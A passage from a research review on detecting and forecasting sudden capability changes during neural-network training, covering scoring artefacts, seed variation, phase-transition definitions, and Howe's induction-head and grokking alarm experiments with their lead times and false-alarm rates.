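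Spectral signals summarise the path that the parameters have taken. One is the share of all movement so far that lies along a single main direction. In a parenthesis run, this share peaked at step 600 and then declined, 2,300 steps before generalisation. It also declined early in modular arithmetic. But on the command task it kept rising during and after generalisation, so an alarm based on a decline would have failed. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (2026) tracks a related quantity, the ratio between the second and third largest singular values of a matrix that describes the training path, in a 51-million-parameter model trained on simple stories. The ratio rose, levelled off and then collapsed. The shift it marks coincided with a plateau in the loss, so it gave no earlier warning than the loss curve.

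Keeping a running average of the gradient takes even less compute, because it requires no extra passes, only enough memory for one more copy of the gradient. Most gradients partly cancel out from batch to batch, so the average grows when successive gradients begin to point in a consistent direction. *ILDR* describes this growth as a possible sign that generalisation is starting.

### Choosing what to log

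| Signal | Needed beforehand | Extra cost | Example of a change found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bend in the loss | Nothing | None | Steep drop as BERT learned grammar |
| Test score | The ability to test for | One test per checkpoint | Rise in BERT's grammar score |
| POLCA | Nothing, but someone must interpret the groups | Hessian directions and very frequent checkpoints | Carrying in addition |
| Restricted and excluded loss | The full mechanism | Little computing, much manual analysis | Circuit forming 8,000 epochs before a jump |
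| Attention to particular words | The structure to look for | One pass over test data | Attention to names during a loss plateau |
| Component-level LLC | How to divide the model into parts | A set of sampling chains per part | Heads separating by type |
| Susceptibilities | Parts and data to compare | Sampling plus many token losses | Induction heads, in a trained model |
| Order of gradient steps | An alarm threshold | 4–20% more passes | Grokking, with widely varying lead times |

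General signals can reveal a change that nobody anticipated, but researchers then have to find out what changed. Specific signals can identify a mechanism as it forms, but researchers can compute them only after finding that mechanism in an earlier model, so none exist for an ability that no model has yet had.

A reasonable compromise would be to choose which checkpoints to examine closely using general signals that take little compute to measure, and to search smaller models for precursors worth tracking in the larger one. Tracking these precursors assumes that the larger model will acquire the ability in the same way. BERT learned some grammar even when Chen and colleagues suppressed its usual attention structure, so not finding a known precursor wouldn't prove that the model lacked the ability.

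## Checking that an apparent jump is real

A logged curve may steepen suddenly because of how the measurements were scored, averaged or plotted, or because of chance in a single run. Each of these causes has its own check. Some of the checks can also reveal abrupt changes that a smooth curve obscures.

### All-or-nothing scores

The best-known dispute about apparent jumps concerns model size rather than training time. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that the jumps came mainly from the researchers' choice of score. Both papers compare finished models, but the choice of score can create an apparent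 jump between successive checkpoints of one run in the same way.

Take a task whose answer is 20 tokens long. Exact match, a common score, counts an answer only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*²⁰:

| Chance of getting each token right | Average wrong tokens per answer | Exact match |
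|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4.0 | 1.2% |
| 0.85 | 3.0 | 3.9% |
| 0.90 | 2.0 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 1.0 | 36% |
| 0.98 | 0.4 | 67% |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.80 to 0.90 adds 11 percentage points to the exact-match score, and raising it from 0.90 to 0.98 adds 55, although the number of wrong tokens falls steadily throughout. A small test exaggerates the effect. At 0.80, a model has a 31% chance of getting every question wrong on a 100-question test, and it would then seem to lack an ability that it has to a slight degree.

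Multiple-choice tests usually score a question 1 if the model gives the right option the highest probability, and 0 otherwise. With two options, if the probability of the right one rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the score changes from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which for two options is the squared difference between that probability and 1, falls only from 0.26 to 0.24.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on arithmetic with OpenAI's GPT-3 models. On problems with four- or five-digit answers, accuracy seemed to jump at a certain model size, but the number of wrong digits in the same outputs fell smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest models turned out to be above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, over 92% of the emergent abilities that an earlier analysis had identified appeared under either exact match or the multiple-choice score.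 For LaMDA, a family of Google models, switching from the multiple-choice score to the Brier score removed the jumps.

Someone monitoring a run can also rescore the outputs with a continuous measure and add test questions. If the jump disappears, per-token accuracy was rising all along and could have given a warning. The change can still matter, because a 20-token command that fails if any token is wrong goes from nearly useless to mostly usable over the range in the table.

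But scoring can't explain every jump. Barez and colleagues conclude that it accounts for some reported cases, but that sharp changes also appear in continuous metrics, in the losses on individual examples and in internal representations during single runs. The gain from context in the induction-head study and the loss on unseen sums in grokking are both continuous measures that changed suddenly. Barez and colleagues still consider it an open question which changes in behaviour reflect real changes in a model's mechanisms.

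### Smooth averages that contain jumps

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that what a network learns comes in discrete pieces, or quanta, which it either has or lacks. It learns the most frequently useful pieces first. If the *k*th piece helps with a share of examples proportional to *k* to the power −(α+1), then after *n* pieces the loss still to be removed is roughly

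$$L_n - L_\infty \propto n^{-\alpha}$$

This is a smooth curve, although every step along it is a jump.

Michaud and colleagues built a dataset that works this way. It has 500 subtasks, each of which is to determine whether the number of 1s among three particular bits of a 100-bit string is odd or even. Part of the input specifies which subtask applies. The loss on each subtask stayed flat for a while and then dropped, at a different time for each, while the average loss fell smoothly. The researchers set α to 0.4, so the most common subtask makes up about 35% of the examples and the hundredth most common about 0.05%. When a network learns the hundredth, its loss on that subtask falls from 0.69 nats, the result of guessing, to almost zero, but the average loss falls by less than 0.0004 nats, too little to notice.

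Ordinary text fits less well with the idea that models learn in discrete pieces. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on about 10 million tokens for several sizes of Pythia, a family of openly released language models. For some tokens, the loss dropped at one particular model size, but for most it fell across several sizes. They suggest this is because most predictions draw on many pieces at once. They concede that it might be simpler to treat learning as smooth throughout, and they say that probably their riskiest assumption is that everything a model learns is discrete. They had only one run per size, so even the sharp drops could be noise.

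Other theories also divide what a network learns into pieces, but differ on how it learns them. In *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024), networks learn the pieces gradually and in parallel rather than one after another. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model predicts well how loss falls with the number of parameters, but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps. The prediction about training steps is the one that matters for working out when events happen within a run.

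Whichever theory is right, a smooth average loss curve doesn't rule out a transition. Researchers can check for one by logging the loss separately for narrow groups of examples. If they don't know the groups in advance, they can look for them with a method such as POLCA.

### Sharp changes built from smooth parts

Many gradually forming heads may also add up to a sharp change, which is how Barez and colleagues interpret the results of *What needs to go right for an induction head?* In the paper's small transformers, several heads in the second layer became induction heads, and their contributions added up. A fully trained network scored about 98% with only its strongest induction head switched on, and about the same with only that head switched off.

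The paper's own experiments suggest a different cause for the sudden drop in loss. When the researchers trained networks with only one working head in the second layer, the loss still dropped suddenly, though later, so the sharpness doesn't depend on adding heads together.

To find the source of the sudden drop, they used a technique called clamping: they supplied some steps of the circuit in perfect form from the start of training and let the network learn the rest. This separated the circuit into three parts, which were recording the previous token, matching the current token to that record, and copying the label to the output. The loss fell smoothly when the network had only copying left to learn, and almost as smoothly when it had only matching left. A sudden drop returned when the network had to learn matching and the previous-token step together.

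Each part is of little use without the others, so their effects multiply. A one-number version of the paper's toy model shows the consequence. Let *a*, *b* and *c* stand for the strengths of the three parts, and let the loss be

$$L=\tfrac{1}{2}(1-abc)^2$$

Gradient descent increases *a* at a rate of *bc*(1 − *abc*). If all three variables are 0.1, that rate is about 0.01. If *a* is 0.1 but *b* and *c* are 1, it is 0.9. When all three start at 0.1, their product takes about 8.1 units of time to grow from 0.001 to 0.125, then another 1.4 to reach 0.73.

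An exact-match score is also a product of smoothly rising quantities, but here the product is inside the network, and changing the metric does not remove the jump. This multiplication also helps explain why internal measurements can give a warning. In the toy calculation, each part has doubled in strength by time 5, when the product is still below 0.01.

Clamping also explained the timing of the drop. More classes made matching harder to learn, more labels made copying harder, and either change delayed the drop. But using clamping to test whether smooth parts produce a sharp change requires new training runs and a good understanding of the circuit, so it suits small models.

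### The time axis

Researchers often plot training on a logarithmic axis, where each tenfold increase in steps takes up the same width. This can make steady improvement look like a late breakthrough. Suppose an ability improves at a constant rate from 0 to 100% over 100,000 steps. On a logarithmic axis that begins at step 1, the curve reaches only 10% four fifths of the way across, then gains the other 90 points in the last fifth.

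A linear axis can also make a gradual change look abrupt. In a run of 100,000 steps, the first 1,000 take up 60% of a logarithmic axis that starts at step 1, but only 1% of a linear one. A loss that falls by the same amount with every tenfold increase in steps is a straight line on the logarithmic axis, but on the linear axis it seems to drop sharply and then level off. The choice of axis also affects some of the stage boundaries found from LLC curves.

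Plotting the curve on both linear and logarithmic axes shows whether the apparent jump depends on the choice of axis, and reporting how many steps or tokens the change took avoids this dependence. Hong and Hong looked for their transition on a linear axis because earlier reports of emergence had mostly relied on logarithmic ones. The linear axis is more relevant for monitoring because people need a certain number of hours to react, and a run completes roughly the same number of steps each hour.

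A change can look gradual relative to the training done so far but abrupt relative to the whole run. In the models that Olsson and colleagues studied, induction heads formed between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. The amount of training doubled over that period, but the added 2.5 billion tokens are less than 1% of a run of 300 billion tokens, the approximate length of Pythia's training.

### One run or many

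van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, repeated Pythia's training with new random seeds, giving ten runs at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. At every size, the models began to give better than random answers at around step 1,000 of 143,000, close to the point where induction heads form.

To compare the runs, the team calculated statistics of the parameters at each checkpoint, such as their overall size and variance. They then fitted a hidden Markov model, which assigns each checkpoint to one of a fixed number of states. The team chose five states for every model size, so the number of transitions partly reflects that choice, but the timing is informative. In the four smaller sizes, each transition came at nearly the same step in every run, with a standard deviation of at most 3,500 steps. In the 410-million-parameter models, the first three transitions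 varied by 21,000 to 24,000 steps, even after excluding the two most unusual runs.

Those two runs had spikes in their loss and finished with worse test scores than the other eight. Their sequences of states departed from the usual one long before their scores fell. But the team needed the sequence from at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict final performance reliably.

General progress was also more repeatable than answers to individual questions. By the end of training, otherwise identical models trained with different seeds agreed only moderately on multiple-choice questions, scoring about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Training a smaller model first may therefore give a fair idea of when broad changes occur, but not of which specific things the larger model will learn.

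The random seed determines whether a model acquires some abilities at all. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They used 200 seeds at each model size. At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, those that succeeded on the longer numbers and those that didn't. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size. A researcher with one run at each size could see either a smooth trend or a sudden breakthrough, depending on the seeds.

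The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues measured the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer, which is continuous, so all-or-nothing scoring did not create them. This measure is still closer to exact match than an average would be. In a second experiment, which used the ordinary loss, they reset the final attention layer and output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion parameters, to random values and retrained it 80 times on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When 10% of the data were questions, some models scored near zero because they never learned the answer format, while others scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. The loss on the questions also split into groups, but the loss on the training data as a whole did not.

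Michaud and colleagues suggested testing whether a sharp drop in loss is real by checking if the average loss over many seeds falls smoothly. But the average can fall smoothly even when every run drops sharply, if the drops happen at different times. It is safer to plot each run separately, or to align the runs at the point where each one's loss falls fastest before averaging. The results from Zhao and colleagues are for finished models rather than checkpoints, but the same reasoning applies to time within a run.

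A frontier run shows only one of the outcomes that different random seeds could produce. If an ability appeared in three of ten smaller trial runs, its absence from any one of them would be weak evidence that the large model won't acquire it.

### Two meanings of "phase transition"

Even a jump that passes all these checks may not be a phase transition in the sense some researchers intend. Many people use the term for any S-shaped curve, where change is slow, then fast, then slow again. Others mean that one solution has replaced another as the favoured one, as steam replaces water above the boiling point. The Bayesian learner's switch from a simple solution to a more accurate one is a phase transition in this second sense.

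The second claim is much stronger. When the research organisation Timaeus launched in 2023 to pursue the developmental agenda, a critic objected that although S-shaped curves clearly occur in larger networks, no known case outside toy models was clearly a phase transition in the stricter sense. The critic thought induction heads were more likely to be several parts that work only in combination.

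The agenda's defenders replied that the theory connects the two meanings. If training takes a network from one solution to another with a lower loss and a higher LLC, the free energy formula implies that, for large enough datasets, a Bayesian learner would make the same switch at some number of examples. Researchers can estimate both LLCs to check whether the second is higher. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* did this for a toy autoencoder, and all the transitions known from its training met the condition. The defenders agreed that nobody had shown this for larger networks, though they were reasonably confident that such cases exist.

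Later evidence supports the critic more than the defenders. The clamping experiments support the explanation based on interacting parts, at least for a small induction circuit. Both accounts could be true, because a Bayesian learner might switch to a circuit made of interacting parts. But in both transformers that Hoogland and colleagues divided into stages, the loss and the LLC fell together in some stages, which therefore don't meet the simple condition. Barez and colleagues avoid the issue by using "phase transition" for any qualitative shift, without assuming that it is discontinuous or that behaviour and mechanisms change together.

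### How common transitions are

Timaeus itself said the strongest criticism it knew was a different one, that transitions exist but it isn't clear how common they are or whether alignment work should target them. If most of what matters forms gradually, a detector of abrupt changes will miss it.

Another critic had the opposite worry, that a detector would go off constantly and be of little use unless it also explained what had changed. Defenders of the approach replied that transitions probably vary in size. Large ones, such as the start of in-context learning, alter how the whole network computes and are easy to find, while small ones are so hard to see that they are unlikely to overwhelm anyone with alarms. A detector may therefore miss small transitions, and the defenders acknowledged that their approach could fail if everything relevant to alignment happens in transitions too small to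 detect with reasonable resources.

The studies above don't settle the matter. In the 500-subtask dataset, nearly all learning happens in jumps, but the designers built the dataset to produce them. In ordinary text, the loss on most tokens improves gradually with model size, which could reflect either smooth learning or many small jumps. A count would also depend on the method, since a five-state hidden Markov model can't find more than five kinds of training period.

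### What counts as fast for a monitor

People monitoring training for safety need to know whether a change can start and finish between two checks, and they can find this out without resolving the dispute over physics. Suppose that per-token accuracy in the 20-token task rises evenly from 0.80 to 0.98 over 10,000 steps, with no abrupt change at any point. Checks of exact match at only steps 5,000 and 10,000 would still give 10% and 67%, with no reading in between. Checks every 500 steps would record the whole rise.

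Running the tests, interpreting them and stopping the run also take time. If they take as long as 2,000 training steps, the monitor in this example would have to trigger at about 21% exact match for the run to stop before exact match reached 50%. Logging per-token accuracy as well would show the steady improvement from the start. If the change is sharp in every continuous measure, the only behavioural remedy is to check more often.

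## Turning a signal into a forecast

More frequent tests shorten the delay before anyone notices a sharp change in behaviour, but they can't give warning before the change starts. An internal measurement might, but nearly all the evidence for this so far is retrospective. According to Barez and colleagues, that includes the evidence for the LLC. Researchers have matched its changes to known events only after training, and nobody has yet used it to predict a transition in advance.

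The same survey describes some methods that forecast what a finished model will do, but not when during a run an ability will appear. One uses smaller models, or an early part of a large model's own training, to predict whether the large model will memorise a particular passage. Another fine-tunes small models on a task and uses the results to predict whether models trained with up to four times more compute will be able to do it.

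### What a forecast has to report

A forecaster has to define the event before the run, and some natural definitions fail. Howe at first counted an ability as present once it reached half of the run's own maximum score. Nobody knows that maximum until the run is over, and a single unusually high score late in training can move the threshold. After this definition failed twice, Howe switched to fixed score thresholds.

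Lead times mean little without a false-alarm rate, and measuring that rate requires runs in which the event never happens. Ecologists faced this problem earlier, with signals meant to warn that a lake or fishery is about to collapse. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, simulated an animal population that dies out if its numbers fall below a threshold. They kept conditions constant, so any collapse happened by chance, and the population collapsed in 266 simulations. Just before these collapses, two standard warning signs, rising variance and a rising correlation between successive measurements, were often stronger than in identical populations that survived, because the chance decline towards the threshold itself produced them.

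Someone who studied only the collapses would have concluded that the signs worked. Boettiger and Hastings compare this to a prosecutor who confuses the chance that an innocent person would match the evidence with the chance that a person who matches it is innocent. With an alarm, the same mistake is to measure how often a warning precedes an event and report it as how often an event follows a warning. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) reports that some systems even show the usual signs all the time without ever having a sudden transition.

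Boettiger and Hastings point out that replicated experiments avoid selection bias, because the experimenter keeps every run, not just the ones that collapsed. Replication is easy with small networks. But not every run without the event is a good test for false alarms. Howe separates runs that would have reached the event with more training, where an alarm may well be correct, from runs that have settled on the wrong internal structure and never will. Howe also creates blocked runs by removing something the ability needs from the data or the architecture, so that the experimenter knows any alarm is false.

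A forecast should also come with an interval, and about nine in ten of a forecaster's 90% intervals should contain the event. Howe sets the width of these intervals using split conformal prediction. He makes forecasts for half of the runs, measures how far each one misses, chooses a width that would have covered 90% of them, and applies it to the other half.

The last requirement is a blind test. The forecaster fixes every threshold and publishes the rule before training new models, then scores the rule once. Howe recorded each rule and prediction in a public, time-stamped log before producing the data it applied to.

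### Earlier predictions

In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tried to use the first 400 steps of a 10,000-step run to predict whether a network would grok. They trained two-layer transformers on modular addition with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. For each combination, they measured how strongly the training loss oscillated early on, after filtering out its slow decline. A map of oscillation strength across the combinations resembled a map of final accuracy on unseen sums, so strong early oscillations suggested that the network would later generalise.

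The prediction covers whether a model will generalise, but not when. The maps also compare runs with different settings, which the experimenter knows before training. A record of which settings worked in earlier runs might predict the outcome equally well. To show that the oscillations improve the prediction, experimenters would need runs with the same settings but different outcomes. Higher learning rates also increased the oscillations without leading directly to grokking.

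Even deciding which networks had failed to grok took some guesswork. Notsawo and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts the generalisation step from the share of the data used for training. They counted a network as a failure if it had not generalised within 1,000 steps after the predicted step, even if it would have done so with more training.

Xu's measurements of whether the order of gradient steps matters do give lead times, but 27 of the 29 runs on the command and parenthesis tasks generalised, which leaves only two for measuring false alarms. The lead also varies widely as a share of the run. Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, trained networks on modular arithmetic with learning rates that differed by up to a factor of 300. The alarm came with 24% of the time to generalisation remaining at the highest learning rate in the comparison,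 and 95% at the lowest. An alarm at step 1,000 could therefore mean generalisation at about step 1,300 or step 20,000. Knowing how the lead depends on the learning rate could narrow this range, but measuring that relationship would require a set of earlier runs.

For induction heads, a date is available before training even begins. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied the batch size *B*, the number of sequences processed in each update, and the context size *C*, the number of tokens in each sequence. They found that the number of updates before induction heads begin to form is approximately

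$$U=\frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

With batches of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, this puts the formation of induction heads at about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. With 512 such sequences per batch, it puts it at about 780 updates, or 407 million tokens. Induction heads therefore form after fewer updates but more tokens when batches are larger. Model size made no significant difference to the timing between 50 million and 7 billion parameters, and repeating six of the configurations with three seeds each gave similar results.

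Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986 across configurations whose batches ranged from about 500 tokens to 2 million. Over such a wide range, a prediction can be well off for one configuration without affecting the correlation much. For the Pythia models, which use batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, the formula gives about 0.8 billion tokens. Howe found almost no induction behaviour in these models at 1.07 billion tokens, so the prediction was too early by roughly a fifth or more.

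Aoyama and colleagues also looked at whether induction heads form at all. They trained 60 models on artificial text, controlling how often a token recurred within a sequence and how reliably the same token followed it. No induction heads formed when either was too low, and reliability mattered more than twice as much as frequency. This helps in making blocked runs because it shows which property of the data to remove.

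By the standards above, the formula has the longest possible lead time, since it predicts when the change will happen before training starts. But it makes the same prediction for every run with the same settings, so it can't show whether a particular run is ahead of or behind schedule.

### Forecasting individual runs

Howe tested whether an internal precursor could fill this gap. The main experiment used 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their random seeds. They learned an artificial language in which each token depends on the one before it and some passages repeat within a sequence. Howe varied the distance between repeats after models in an early trial copied by position, without needing induction heads.

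The event occurred when a model's advantage on repeated random sequences reached 2 nats at two checks in a row. All 30 models reached this point between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm went off when any head in the first layer reached a previous-token score of 0.10, which measures how much the head attends to the previous token. Howe expected a previous-token head to form before the induction circuit because the circuit needs one.

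| Signal | Rank correlation with the event | Median lead |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | 0.977 | 975 steps |
| Training loss below 2.077 | 0.977 | 50 steps |
| Gradual early improvement in copying | −0.03 | Not applicable |

The previous-token head gave between 825 and 1,125 steps of notice, about 15% of the time to the event. The loss rule triggered when the loss was already dropping, and in at least one run it was 25 steps late. But Howe had planned to compare the signals only by rank correlation, and on that test the previous-token head did no better than the loss rule, which had an unfair advantage because Howe chose its threshold with hindsight. The paper reports this as a failed prediction.

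In this experiment, the slight improvement in copying behaviour before the sudden rise was unrelated to when the rise came, but the internal circuit helped predict the timing.

How much the alarm adds depends on how well someone could predict the event without it. A person who had seen a few of these runs and always guessed step 6,525, the middle of the range, would never have been wrong by more than 875 steps, or 13%. The alarm narrowed the window from 1,750 steps to 300, which is a real improvement, but the timing varied little to begin with. Howe had required the step of the latest event to be at least 1.3 times that of the earliest for the test to be worthwhile, and the actual ratio was 1.31.

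Howe set the interval using 15 of the runs and checked it on the other 15. The resulting rule was to expect the event 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. Howe then applied the rule, unchanged, to two new configurations. Each test also included blocked runs. In the first experiment, ten of these had no repeated passages in their data and five had only one layer.

| Test | What changed | Events inside the interval | False alarms | Median lead |
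|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other half of the 30 runs | Seeds only | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 975 steps |
| First blind test | Wider model, less repetition | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 | 1,012 steps |
| Second blind test | Different artificial language | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 | 987.5 steps |

The first row alone is fairly weak evidence, because even a rule with a true coverage of 82% would get 15 out of 15 about one time in twenty. The blind tests matter more. Howe had expected the fixed delay to be the part most likely to fail on a new configuration, but it held in both tests.

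### A language that caused false alarms

The blocked runs were an easier test than Howe had intended. Howe had predicted that previous-token heads would form in the runs without repetition and cause false alarms, but their scores never rose above 0.061. In this language, a model needs only the current token to predict the next one as well as possible, unless a passage is repeating. Without repetition, a model gains nothing by attending to the previous token, so neither the precursor nor the ability formed.

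Howe therefore designed a second language in which the next token also depends on the token before the current one. This makes previous-token heads useful even when nothing repeats. Getting the difficulty right took three attempts. In one version, the dependence was too hard to learn, so forming the heads didn't help. In another, it was so rich that induction didn't appear before training ended.

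In the version that worked, the simple alarm went off in all 10 blocked runs, between steps 650 and 4,400. Howe had predicted this too. The alarm correctly detected a previous-token head each time, but the head had formed for a different purpose. Real text contains many patterns that depend on the previous token, so a large language model is probably closer to this second language than to the first.

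The fix was to require two signs at the same check, the previous-token head and a gradual improvement in copying. Neither sign was reliable alone, as the copying signal also went off too soon in 2 of the 10 runs that learned induction. Together they caused no false alarms in the 10 blocked runs of the new language or the 10 runs without repetition in the old one. In the 10 successful runs, the combined alarms came in exactly the same order as the events, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. A different alarm, based on the first signs of the induction heads, also avoided false alarms but gave only 550 steps of warning.

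It isn't clear why the combined alarm predicted the timing of the event so well. The heads probably formed early in the successful runs too, which would mean that the copying signal determined when the alarm went off. Yet in the first language, early improvement in copying did not predict timing. The perfect ranking comes from only 10 successful runs in one language of this kind, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

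### From a fixed delay to a proportion

The same delay of about 975 steps had worked in three settings, and Howe changed the speed of training to try to find out what determined it. Halving the learning rate made the delay 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. A forecast based on the original delay would have been far too early in both cases.

The ratio of alarm time to event time stayed roughly constant. Across 80 runs from all the experiments, the median ratio was 84.3%, with half of the runs between 82.5% and 86.5% and all of them between 73.9% and 89.8%. The expected event time is therefore about 1.19 times the alarm time. The two blind tests had succeeded because their changes happened to have little effect on how quickly the models learned.

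Howe found this pattern after seeing the data, so it needed its own blind test. The new rule predicted that the event would come between 1.11 and 1.36 times the alarm time, and all five events at a new learning rate fell within that range. The actual multiples were between 1.160 and 1.226, close to the predicted 1.19.

The broader rule is much less precise. If an alarm comes at step 5,500, the event should follow between steps 6,105 and 7,480. This window of 1,375 steps is over four times as wide as the fixed interval and not much narrower than the full range of event times in the original 30 runs. But the rule can still work when a change of settings has made the old event times useless.

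The 80 runs also don't all use the same alarm. Howe used the combined alarm for the second language, where the simple one reacts to the wrong thing. The 84% therefore comes from alarms already chosen to suit the language, and assuming it for a new signal would be risky. Xu's alarm in modular arithmetic came anywhere from 5% to 76% of the way to generalisation. Howe hasn't established why the proportion is constant, but suggests that the ability may be competing with other things the network could learn.

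Nobody has tested the rule on a long training run. If it transferred to one, and the run completed the same number of steps each day, the alarm for an event on day 60 would go off on about day 51, roughly nine days ahead. Whoever saw the alarm would know only that the event should come between about day 56 and day 69, so the notice could be as short as five and a half days.

### What zero false alarms can show

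With the right alarm for each language, Howe had no false alarms in 33 blocked runs. This doesn't mean that the false-alarm rate is zero. If the true rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing none in 33 is (1 − *p*)³³. That chance falls to 5% when

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/33}\approx 0.087$$

At 95% confidence, the true rate could therefore still be almost 9%. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 1% would take about 300 blocked runs without a false alarm.

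There is less evidence for the difficult cases. Only 10 of the 33 runs used the language in which previous-token heads are useful on their own, and 10 runs without a false alarm are consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 26%. The calculation also assumes that future runs resemble the ones tested. The simple alarm was right on all 15 of the original blocked runs but wrong on all 10 in the new language, so testing it on many more of the easy blocked runs would not have revealed the problem.

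How often an alarm is correct depends on how common the event is. Suppose an ability emerges in one run out of 20, and an alarm catches every case but also goes off in 9% of the other runs. Among 1,000 runs, there would be 50 correct alarms and about 86 false ones, so only 37% of alarms would be correct. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, 84% would be correct.

### Checkpoints from public models

Howe also looked for the precursor in language models that other groups had trained and released. In Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters, the previous-token score was 0.37 after 1.07 billion training tokens, about ten times its initial level. At that point the models showed almost no ability to copy, and their advantage on repeated sequences was only 0.022 nats. By the next checkpoint Howe used, at about 2.1 billion tokens, that advantage had risen to 9.7 nats.

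The same order appeared in two generations of OLMo, a family of models from the research institute AllenAI. After 8 billion tokens, the first-generation model had a previous-token score of 0.43, but its copying was still below Howe's threshold. The second-generation model had formed the precursor by 1 billion tokens, but couldn't copy at all then. Aoyama and colleagues had left out the OLMo models because they expected induction heads to form before the first available checkpoint, at 4 billion tokens. Howe's measurement suggests that the first-generation model was only partway through the change at 8 billion.

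These results support the claim that previous-token heads come first in models trained on real text by different teams. They don't test the forecast, because the checkpoints are too far apart. The ability appeared between 8 and 12 billion tokens in one OLMo model and between 1 and 21 billion in the other, so the lead could have been almost any length within those ranges. All the Pythia models Howe examined changed between the same two checkpoints, so there are no differences in timing to predict. The repeated Pythia runs that van der Wal and colleagues released provide the missing seeds, but researchers could use them to test the forecast only if they include enough checkpoints from this early period.

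The smallest Pythia model also lost much of its induction behaviour later, with its induction score falling from 0.93 to 0.36 by 67 billion training tokens. A monitor that stops checking once an ability has appeared would miss a loss like this.

### Where forecasting failed in grokking

Howe worked out most of these standards on grokking, where many of the forecasting methods failed. This part of the paper uses 466 training runs, some of transformers learning modular arithmetic and others of simpler networks learning to recognise handwritten digits. In some runs, Howe altered the training in ways that changed the timing of the jump by a factor of up to about 100, for example by holding the overall size of the weights fixed.

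A forecaster that combined several measurements worked well at first. On held-out runs, it gave a median of 10,400 steps of notice, or 60% of the delay before generalisation, with no false alarms in networks that had learned the wrong structure. It then gave 18,000 steps of notice on a fresh set of runs, far above Howe's pass mark of 5,200.

The result changed when Howe fitted the forecaster only on ordinary runs and tested it on altered ones. An alarm based on weight size now had a median lead of zero, because the altered networks generalised with weights held at sizes where ordinary networks never did. The combined forecaster did even worse, because it relied on weight size to avoid false alarms and the new training method had broken the relationship between weight size and generalisation. A simpler probe of the network's internal representations still gave between 4,400 and 16,400 steps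 of notice, but it was prone to false alarms in networks that only looked about to generalise.

The usual way to reduce a monitor's false alarms is to add information about what normal past runs looked like. When developers change the training recipe, that information may be wrong, and the monitor may then fail to go off when it should. Testing it on more runs with the old recipe wouldn't reveal this problem.

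Howe found a partial solution by combining the simpler probe with a limit on weight size taken from separate experiments on why grokking happens. This still gave 12,400 steps of notice on the altered runs, 53% of the delay, and missed no events. But it required understanding what makes generalisation possible in these networks. Thresholds that Howe had only fitted to data did not transfer between arithmetic and digit recognition in either direction.

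In one set of arithmetic runs, no forecaster could give useful warnings while staying within Howe's 5% limit on false alarms. Some of the networks had formed all the internal structure that usually precedes generalisation, but something else prevented them from generalising. These networks showed more apparent progress than successful networks did before their jump.

The most impressive early result came from a probe that analysed the network's internal activity without using the correct answers, which would make it especially valuable for an ability that nobody knows how to test. Its median lead was 34,200 steps, more than three times that of the combined forecaster. But when Howe tested it again on new runs, with the criteria fixed in advance, it gave warnings in networks that never generalised. A closer look showed that it had mostly been detecting which runs Howe had altered. It had seemed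 to predict the jump because altered runs also generalised at different times.

Howe made a smaller mistake with a similar effect in one analysis, choosing an alarm threshold using a group that contained only one run without the event. Any threshold that triggered no alarm in that run would have passed. Howe later required at least five runs without the event in every group used to fit or test an alarm, but five are still too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Even if none of the five sets off the alarm, the true rate could be as high as 45%.

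### How far the successful result reaches

The language-model forecasts concern one ability, induction, in two-layer models trained on artificial languages. Induction was also a favourable choice because researchers had already identified its circuit, and one part of the circuit has to exist before the whole can work. For most abilities that would worry a developer, nobody knows the mechanism or whether any part of it forms early. Howe's method can only measure how good a precursor is once someone has proposed it.

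The blocked runs may be the easiest part to reuse. Developers could remove the relevant material from a smaller model's training data and record how often the alarm goes off. They could also do this in a version where the precursor is still useful for something else. Howe thinks this is possible in principle at any scale, and that a shared collection of such runs would be the most useful thing to carry over. How a developer should respond to an alarm in a frontier run is a separate problem.

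The language-model tests leave out an important case: runs that fail to learn an ability by chance. Every run in Howe's main experiment learned induction, and the only language-model runs that failed to learn it were ones Howe had blocked on purpose. Zhao and colleagues found that, for other abilities, the seed alone can decide whether a model acquires them. A monitor would then have to tell two very similar runs apart without a clue as obvious as a missing layer or missing data. The closest comparison in Howe's work is the set of arithmetic networks that had built the right structure but still didn't generalise, and every forecaster failed on those.

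## Taking the learning coefficient to billion-parameter models

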